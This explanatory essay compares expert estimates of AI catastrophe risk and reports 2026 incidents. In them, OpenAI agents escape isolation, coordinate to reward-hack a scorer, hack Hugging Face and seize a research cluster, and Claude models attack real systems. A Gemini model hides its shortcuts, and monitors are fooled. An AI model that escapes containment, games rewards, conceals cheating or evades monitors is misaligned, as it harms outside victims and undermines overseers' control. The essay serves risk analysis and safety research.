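Like Google DeepMind's risk areas, these scenarios don't divide neatly into technical and institutional failures. One reader tried to use the results to compare the importance of alignment research and improving cooperation. Clarke replied that the scenarios overlap and don't correspond to separate fields of work, since some kinds of cooperation would probably reduce the risk of both misalignment and war.

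### Christiano's 2023 estimates

In 2023, Paul Christiano published a breakdown that gives a probability for the catastrophe as well as for its types. The period runs for ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but more capable AI that they build does | 7% |
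| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

AI takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points. The other 24 come from rapid technological change that people handle badly. Christiano's examples include war, terrorism, a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and "driving ourselves crazy". He wouldn't describe all of these as catastrophes "from AI", because AI might only speed up the invention of whatever did the damage.

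Christiano warned that his numbers were best guesses and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with his actual estimate of 15%. He thought the 50% was hard to interpret because it is unclear what "no effort" would mean when companies have their own reasons to make AI behave well.

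A reader suggested estimating the risk of catastrophe on the assumption that efforts to govern AI prove insufficient, and put that risk above 95%. But if "insufficient" means that the efforts fail to prevent catastrophe, the risk is 100% by definition, however hard alignment is. A useful assumption has to describe what people do to govern AI without specifying whether it works.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still included an illustration of Christiano's 2023 view. But his 22% estimate for takeover is probably out of date, since Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he now sees a high risk of takeover within three years. The closest recent equivalent comes from Lifland, whose figures for a verified slowdown leave a 30% chance of futures that avoid misaligned takeover but aren't great. Those futures need not be catastrophic, so the 30% isn't directly comparable with Christiano's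 24 points.

### Why totals differ

Two people can agree about alignment and still give very different estimates of total risk. In reply to Christiano, one reader estimated the chance of takeover at 24%, close to his 22%, but put the total chance of doom at only 31%. The reader assigned another 33% to outcomes that fit none of the categories, but attributed the difference mainly to greater doubt about catastrophes other than takeover. The reader said the world seemed robust enough that ruining it some other way would take active effort.

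People whose totals differ widely can also nearly agree about extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on a podcast that his p(doom) was about 12% and that the chance of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. A commenter who compared these figures with Christiano's gave a p(doom) five times as high, 60%, but a 10% chance of extinction by 2050.

Carlsmith excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people or in which misaligned AI causes the disaster without seeking power. His 5% should therefore be compared with Christiano's 22% for takeover, not with the 46%, although the 5% and 22% estimates cover different periods.

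Which outcomes a person counts as catastrophe also affects how useful alignment research or a slowdown seems. If a policy halved the risk of takeover from 22% to 11%, it would remove half of the danger for someone who counts only takeover. Christiano's total would fall from 46% to 35%, a reduction of less than a quarter, if everything else stayed the same.

Even a fall from 46% to 24% may be too optimistic, because a world that avoids takeover can still go wrong in other ways. In Christiano's breakdown, other catastrophes make up 24 of the 78 percentage points without a takeover, or about 31%. If perfect alignment prevented every takeover and the worlds it saved faced the same risk, the total would fall only to 31%.

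## Technical and institutional causes in the AI incidents of 2026

Nobody can check how an estimate divides a catastrophe that hasn't happened into technical and institutional causes. In 2026, AI systems broke into other organizations' computers during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a mistake at Google led a model to stop mentioning many of its shortcuts. None of these incidents was an existential catastrophe, but their causes should be easier to separate because they left logs, training records and staff decisions to examine.

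### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran copies of them as agents, each working through a long task alone, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. To see their full abilities, it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

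Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many were working on tasks that nobody had realized were impossible. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, a form of reward hacking, which means getting a reward without doing the intended task. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

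The attack was not the first sign of trouble. OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to one of the hacking evaluations, but they advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service; they take it offline and begin to block the weaknesses they have found |
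| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 8–13 | Agents find another way out and break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, links it to the attack and begins to contain it |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. But it called the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including tasks that seemed impossible, persistent agents and messages between them. The evolutionary biologist Hochberg (2026) replies in *Fixed or just hidden?* that none of these is unusual. Benchmarks often contain broken tasks, and developers build agents to persist. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

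California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The allegation concerns the standard of care. If a reasonable developer would have foreseen the attack, ordinary caution should have been enough to prevent it.

We can place the attack in the four-case table by replacing "catastrophe" with "incident". The failure was institutional if careful developers would have kept the tests paused until they understood why agents were cooperating to cheat, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started work only after the tests resumed. If careful developers only have to repair the weaknesses that staff know about, the failure looks technical, because OpenAI made repairs in early July and the attack happened anyway.

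Careful work could also mean training agents that don't attack outsiders. Anthropic tested its own models in a simulation of the attack. None of its eight production models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that better training might have prevented the attack, although the simulation was much simpler than the real events and did not include OpenAI's models.

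The institutional and technical causes also reinforced each other. The research model behind most of the attack was trained while agents were already using an improvised message board, and Hochberg notes that its training reinforced the use of such channels. A lapse that OpenAI failed to correct in May might therefore have shaped how the model behaved in July.

The independent evidence comes from METR, which looked almost entirely at the period from July 7 to 13. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned repairs. What we know about the institutional causes therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in defending its conduct, and from a state that is suing it. METR wants broader investigations, and The Decoder reports that it has urged companies to find out what "motives" drive misbehavior and how training and deployment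 conditions produce them.

### Claude on the open internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and, on July 30, reported three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. It later found a fourth. In each incident, a Claude model was taking part in a hacking exercise built by the same outside company. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

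Anthropic then re-ran the three incidents it had found first from points partway through, sometimes changing the evidence in front of the model:

| Model | What it did | What the re-runs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | It kept attacking despite clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
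| Internal research model | Broke into outside systems, then stopped when it realized they were real | It usually continued, so its decision to stop may have been luck |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | It attacked much less often when given clues that it had no authorization |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and TechSpot quotes its phrase "failure of operational security". In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar similarly treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents mainly as failures of containment.

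In September, Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation, which had relied too heavily on the models' own statements that they were in a simulation. It now blames two forms of misalignment as well as the configuration error. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. For example, other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence out of context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

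Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But good model behavior would also have prevented them, so poor isolation and bad model behavior each account for every incident, just as rushing and difficulty can each account for the whole of a catastrophe. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test with no configuration error, where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

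Part of the misalignment also goes back to a decision by Anthropic. When it trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't get past an obstacle. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without, found the version without them much more usable, and released it, although that version did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls this a mistake and no longer thinks the tasks did much to make the model lazy, so including them may have reduced usability very little.

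A later experiment comes close to measuring the same outcome at two levels of care. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished its training with a wider range of these tasks. In simulated tests that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, so the extra alignment training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

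The four incidents are institutional failures if the standard of care is to check the internet connection. If the standard is to build a model that behaves well even when containment fails, the classification depends on how much time the developer has. In a simulated hacking exercise designed to provoke bad behavior, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. Judged by what Anthropic could achieve by September, most of the original behavior was avoidable and the rest was a technical failure.

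### Google's misplaced penalty

Google's case involved no outside victims. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This gave the model an incentive to stop writing about its shortcuts, even if it kept taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

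In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout. So the misplaced penalty probably caused the silence, but it may not have caused the extra cheating. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

Preventing this error required no new science. In an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Hochberg describes, researchers penalized a model whenever a second model caught it cheating. With enough training, the penalized model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent. AI developers therefore already knew about this risk, just as engineers already had a way to assess the danger to Baltimore's bridge. In the four-case table, the silence is an institutional failure.

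But nothing in Google's account suggests that anyone was rushing, and even careful organizations make configuration errors. No real company meets a standard of care that allows no slips. If the standard allows occasional slips, developers who meet it will still have a few accidents. Those accidents are technical failures by definition, even though everyone involved knew how to avoid them.

Putting the penalty in the right place would not stop the model from taking shortcuts. It might not stop concealment either, according to a simple model by Hochberg. Success is worth 1, cheating costs *k* and hiding the cheating costs a further *c*. A monitor catches some of the cheating, and the developer withholds the reward whenever it does. Suppose the monitor catches open cheating often enough that hiding it pays. On a task with no honest solution, the penalty then eliminates cheating only if

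share of hidden cheating that the monitor catches > 1 − *c* − *k*

If *c* and *k* are both 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating. Otherwise, the penalty can replace open cheating with hidden cheating, and the developer may believe the penalty has worked.

Hochberg finds two remedies that don't always encourage concealment. Developers can repair the task so that cheating earns no reward, or they can reward a model for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI is now adding rewards for such reports. More care would therefore help, but developers can repair only the flaws they find.

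### From incidents to catastrophe estimates

Whenever an AI agent breaks into another company, the agent has misbehaved and the safeguard meant to contain it has failed. Neither problem alone causes a break-in, so we can't use the number of break-ins to estimate which problem is more common, or how often a careful developer would fail.

Incidents can still change our view of how careful developers are. Take the worked example with four levels of difficulty, in which effort is rushed (60%), careful (30%) or very long (10%). Suppose there is a 90% chance of incidents like these if effort is rushed, 30% if it is careful and 10% if it is very long. These figures are invented. After seeing the incidents, we should raise the probability of rushed effort to 84%. What happens to the risk under careful effort depends on whether the incidents also tell us anything about difficulty:

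| | Before the incidents | After, if they say nothing about difficulty | After, if they are a third less likely when alignment needs little work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under two years of careful effort | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| Excess risk from haste | 22 points | 33 points | 37 points |
| **Total risk** | **52%** | **63%** | **70%** |

In the middle column, the incidents raise the total by 11 points, all of it institutional. The technical share rises only in the last column, where we assume that misbehavior by today's systems is evidence about how hard it will be to align much stronger ones. We can't determine from the incidents whether that assumption is right.

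Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix the particular failures it found. In simulated tasks that a model could complete only by testing or breaking out of its isolated environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But progress has not been steady. In the simulated hacking exercise, the older Claude Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs, a lower rate than Mythos 5.1's.

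Methods for catching misbehavior may also work less well on more capable models. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in its incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic expects auditing to get harder as models become more capable, and it calls the robust alignment of extremely powerful models an unsolved technical problem.

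Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a more general reason for pessimism. Training will favor breaking a safety rule if an agent gets more reward for breaking it than for following it, even after penalties. More training may then make the agent better at avoiding the monitor. An agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. If Baum is right, developers could work carefully for years with current methods and still fail, and they would need a different training method.

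Anthropic's experiment with the half-trained copy of Mythos 5 is some evidence against this, because alignment training reduced biased reasoning in situations it had not covered. But those situations were also simulated, and the model may have noticed. The result doesn't show what a much more capable model would do when it could cause real harm.

These incidents were also fairly easy to stop once people understood them, but stronger systems might not be. Platformer points out that between July 13 and 19, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and treats this as a step toward an AI takeover. OpenAI began to contain its agents the next day. More capable agents might use a week like that to make themselves much harder to shut down. A standard of care that relies on stopping would then also require developers to notice the danger sooner.

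Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come before a trillion-dollar one, and hoped that people would respond adequately. OpenAI did not halt the tests after internal warnings in May and June, and halted them for only about two days after those of early July. After the public attack, both companies tightened their monitoring and isolation. Accidents may therefore improve care more when outsiders can see them, and a system that has learned to conceal its misbehavior would cause fewer visible accidents.

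## What the splits show about where experts disagree

Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50%. They then estimate the risk if developers spent two careful years on safety before building anything capable of takeover, but could not stop altogether. Ruth puts that risk at 45% and Omar puts it at 10%. Haste therefore adds 5 percentage points of risk in Ruth's estimate and 40 in Omar's.

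Their government is considering three measures. A rule would hold every developer to the two-year standard. A research program would halve the risk under careful effort but leave the excess risk from haste unchanged. A halt would prevent the catastrophe if it lasted, but it has only a 60% chance of lasting, and the risk would return to 50% if it failed.

| Measure | Ruth's estimate of the risk | Omar's estimate of the risk |
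|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Two-year rule | 45% | 10% |
| Research program | 27.5% | 45% |
| Halt | 20% | 20% |

Ruth ranks the halt first and the rule last, while Omar ranks the rule first and the research program last. A survey of only their p(doom) would show no disagreement.

The choice between the rule and the halt depends on how likely the halt is to last. If T is the total estimate, R is the risk under careful effort and h is the chance that the halt lasts, the halt leaves a risk of T × (1 − h). It leaves less risk than the rule when

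h > 1 − R/T

Ruth should prefer the halt if it has more than a 10% chance of lasting, and Omar only if it has more than an 80% chance. Both thresholds would be higher if we also counted the benefits of AI that a halt would delay. Someone whose two estimates were 5% and 4.5% would have the same threshold as Ruth but less reason to accept the drawbacks of either measure.

Few of the experts in this debate have published both numbers, so we have to infer the missing one from their arguments.

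### Soares, MIRI and Kokotajlo

Nate Soares and his colleagues at MIRI are closest to Ruth. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, we should expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. Engineers adjust a huge network of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, so it may end up with goals that only resemble the intended ones. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

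A superintelligent AI with the wrong goal would also resist correction. Developers normally make AI work by letting it fail and fixing it, but they might not get the chance to fix this one after its first serious failure.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon, but they think such a response could prevent it. Nearly all of this risk counts as technical if the standard of care excludes stopping, as it does for Ruth and Omar, but as institutional if careful developers may stop.

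Soares applied the same reasoning to Plan A, the verified slowdown that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend. In a response quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to accept this and stop. He would prefer a halt, but thinks that if humanity were especially competent and lucky, attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt instead.

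Kokotajlo is closer to Omar, because he thinks people could probably solve alignment within a decade if AI did most of the work, but expects them to race instead. He and Soares agree that racing would probably end in disaster, but disagree about what a careful decade of research would achieve.

### Karnofsky and Shlegeris

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety barely grew and made no surprising discoveries.

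Karnofsky suggested that developers might find AI systems of roughly human ability easy to align. Developers could train some systems to argue that others are dangerous, search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves, or train models on their own internal states. Safe systems might then greatly outnumber unsafe ones and do much of the remaining research. Those safe systems might find a cheap way to align stronger AI, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments act. Karnofsky expected all of this to look messy, but he compared it to a bednet with large holes, which may still prevent malaria.

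He considered three main objections: AI might become far stronger than people too quickly for any of this to help, human-level systems might already have ambitious goals of their own, or a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely. If each had a 49% chance and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be about 13%, which fits his "better than 10%".

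Karnofsky's claim is modest. A 13% chance of success leaves an 87% risk of takeover, close to MIRI's figure for extinction, although the two outcomes differ. He was describing a very low level of care, so someone could accept his claim and still think, like Omar, that careful effort would remove most of the risk. Part of his optimism is also out of date. In 2023, the most capable models had received only a little reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Developers now use far more of it, which Karnofsky thought would make deception more likely.

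Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research made a related argument in a 2025 reply to MIRI. He thinks AI systems about as good as people at most work may exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. If so, by the time developers face superintelligence, most people will realize how important AI is, and researchers will have an enormous workforce. They will be able to study whether the weaker systems become misaligned and test ways of preventing it. They could also give risky jobs to these systems, which people could probably control even if they were misaligned.

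Shlegeris estimated that a three-year period like this would make takeover about a third as likely. Even so, he put the overall chance of takeover at about 35%. An estimator who imagines two careful years without this workforce may therefore overstate the technical share.

### The sceptics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not divide an estimate by cause, because they don't think the estimate has a sound basis. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events to count, as car insurers do, nor a precise model, as poker players do.

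They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that have not happened yet. The same distinction applies to technical and institutional failure. Research could reveal how difficult alignment is, as better measurements revealed the asteroid's path, while developers' future conduct is more like nuclear war.

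Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to catch misaligned systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a system and use other AI to help detect lies. They want governments to get better at absorbing shocks of any kind, for example through early warning systems and incident reporting. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organizations, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

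The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against the argument about caution. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before anyone had given them an important job, and OpenAI had resumed its tests after earlier warnings. But people did stop the agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it.

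In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the technical premise more directly. They are founders of Mechanize, an AI company that critics accuse of endangering the world, and they are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book's central claim is that current training methods produce AI systems with alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that its main examples, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, are all distinctly human behaviors.

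Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which hold none of what the animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so it is more like human learning. Someone raised in a culture that considers charging interest on loans immoral will probably believe that too, and Barnett and colleagues expect training to shape AI systems just as predictably.

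They do accept that reward hacking is a plausible risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how a scorer worked, which looks more like reward hacking than an alien plan. In a post for the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) emphasize other aspects of the events, such as agents coordinating in swarms to gain resources and choosing leaders. Both sides can find support in these events, so the argument about motives remains unsettled.

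### Hubinger's and Christiano's warnings

Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His estimate doesn't separate technical from institutional failure, but the rest of his post suggests an emphasis on technical failure. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he believes Anthropic is "trying its best" but does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one.

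A company doing its best under competition may still fall short of careful effort. If Anthropic has no plan because it has had too little time, more time might remove much of the risk. Hubinger's estimate is therefore consistent with either Ruth's view or Omar's, though with smaller numbers.

Maxwell's article also describes the estimate as the chance of extinction "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post, which the article quotes in full, doesn't include that condition. Adding it turns his overall estimate into one conditional on poor safeguards, which makes the danger sound more institutional. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives the figure without the condition.

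Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, comes closer to separating the causes. In a Toronto lecture that November, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance of AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development sharply, but thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then.

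Christiano gives a number for the fast case but not for the slow one. Many people would call either a 10% or a 45% chance of takeover exceptionally high, so we can't tell from his words whether slowing down would remove most of the risk or very little of it.

In a podcast interview later that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If almost all of the year's risk comes from superintelligence, his estimates imply a well over 30% chance of takeover if developers reach it at full speed, because the full-speed risk is significantly more than 10% and 10% ÷ 1/3 = 30%.

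Part of Christiano's worry is institutional. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access at OpenAI and Anthropic to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. Poor security therefore adds to the risk, and extra time alone would not fix it.

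Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes the coin flip as a 50% chance of disaster "if we press ahead as fast as we can". This keeps the important condition but drops the three-year limit. Quoting the 50% alone would present a worst-case estimate as an overall one.

### Does blaming the companies hide the difficulty?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly". One objection is that blaming the companies makes the danger sound like misconduct that better leaders or stricter rules could fix. If even well-meaning developers don't know how to align superintelligence, a more responsible industry might still build the same dangerous systems. In Ruth's case, the two-year rule lowers the risk only from 50% to 45%.

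This is a good objection to the idea that a responsible company could safely build superintelligence today. It is a weaker objection to Coxon, who complained that companies are racing to build it at all, because a company without a plan can still decide not to proceed.

The harder alignment is, the more a company would have to give up to act responsibly. It might lose a few months if alignment is easy, but it might have to give up its most valuable product if alignment is very hard. According to Coxon, Anthropic understands the danger but carries on because it fears that others would be less responsible. Companies in that position may need a law or an agreement before any of them will give up that much.

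Developers' conduct also determines whether anyone notices how hard the problem is. Christiano thinks that companies' methods for assessing risk are probably too immature to show when things start to go wrong. Soares thinks people probably wouldn't heed a warning even if they got one. MIRI gives three reasons to expect misaligned superintelligence, of which two are technical and the third is the field's failure to approach the problem seriously.

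Someone can therefore blame the companies without thinking that alignment is easy. Ruth and Omar could both agree with Coxon's criticism, but Omar would want a responsible company to build superintelligence carefully, while Ruth would want it not to build it at all.

### How much time is enough?

Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment may well be as hard as the Apollo program, although he is somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P vs. NP. MIRI thinks safe methods probably exist in principle but regards finding them as a long-term hope.

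Such views are hard to compare in years because AI may do most of the research. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem while they are rapidly improving. Soares expects this kind of research to produce wrong answers.

AI systems can do a great deal of research, but they might be much less reliable at alignment research than at mathematics. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. Mathematicians can check a proof, often with software that verifies every step, but nobody can fully check a method for aligning superintelligence before superintelligence exists.

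Researchers could test this by planting hidden faults in AI models, asking teams of people and AI systems to find and repair them, and measuring how often the teams were confident but wrong. If confident teams were nearly always right, even about unfamiliar kinds of fault, Soares should become more optimistic about what a slowdown could achieve. If people and AI often agreed on a wrong answer, Kokotajlo should doubt that a decade would be enough.

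### Will failures show before it is too late?

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Every safety method must already work by then. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft is hard to control but could not easily take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend time in a similar position, where people can observe problems and fix them.

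Shlegeris made this more precise by separating the capability level at which AI systems begin to want to take over from the level at which they could succeed. If they start wanting to take over long before they are able to, researchers can study the problem while it is still fairly safe. If the ability comes long before the desire, people will have powerful AI that isn't plotting against them and can help with alignment. The worst case is that AI reaches both levels at about the same time.

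The time available depends on the distance between the two levels and on the speed of progress:

Time available = distance between the levels ÷ speed of progress

If the levels are a year apart at today's speed, doubling the speed would leave six months between them. Going faster can therefore leave researchers too little time to study a visible problem they could otherwise have corrected, even if the AI systems are no harder to align.

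MIRI warns that the first AI systems to attempt deception will be bad at it, which may persuade some observers that deception isn't dangerous. It also warns that rejecting models with alarming thoughts may drive those thoughts "underground". Google's misplaced penalty led a model to stop mentioning many of its shortcuts, which is an example of that danger, though shortcuts in a small training run are very different from a plot to take over.

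Researchers could get better evidence by giving auditors a series of increasingly capable models, including some that other researchers had trained to hide a dangerous goal. If the auditors caught nearly all of those, and their success rate didn't fall as the models improved, MIRI should give more weight to the chance of finding failures in time. If their success rate fell steadily, Barnett and colleagues should put less trust in fixing problems as they appear. The auditors must not know in advance which models have hidden goals, because they won't know this in real development.

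### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Hubinger thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he doesn't take this as strong evidence that future ones will be. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic similarly says alignment research is "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. People can still check much of the models' work.

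Yudkowsky made a stronger version of this point in his discussion with Shlegeris, comparing AI to a dragon that someone raises in a city. However much the owner learns from the small dragon, those lessons have to work on one that can burn the city down, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. Shlegeris agreed that some risk is unavoidable but saw no reason to think the lessons would probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia even though nobody has tested it there. Whether the lessons carry over depends on whether the two situations are similar in the relevant ways, and neither analogy shows whether they are.

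Developers could collect evidence by writing down, before they train a new model, how well they expect their existing safety methods to work on it. Pessimists should become more hopeful if the methods keep working without major changes, and optimists should worry if the results keep surprising developers.

The size of the change depends on what each side expected. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that current methods will fail on superintelligence. She gives them a 60% chance of passing a test on the next model if they will fail on superintelligence, and a 90% chance if they will work. Her confidence that they will fail should drop from 90% to 86% after one pass, and to 54% after five if each model is an independent test.

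But if Ruth thinks a pass is 90% likely either way, even a hundred successes should not change her mind. This is the fair part of the complaint by Barnett and colleagues that theories of AI doom can't be tested. A pessimist should say in advance which results with weaker systems would be surprising, and so should an optimist who interprets every new failure as just another problem to fix. Even then, they may disagree about the final step, because tests on systems too weak to take over can't show for certain how a system will behave once it could succeed.
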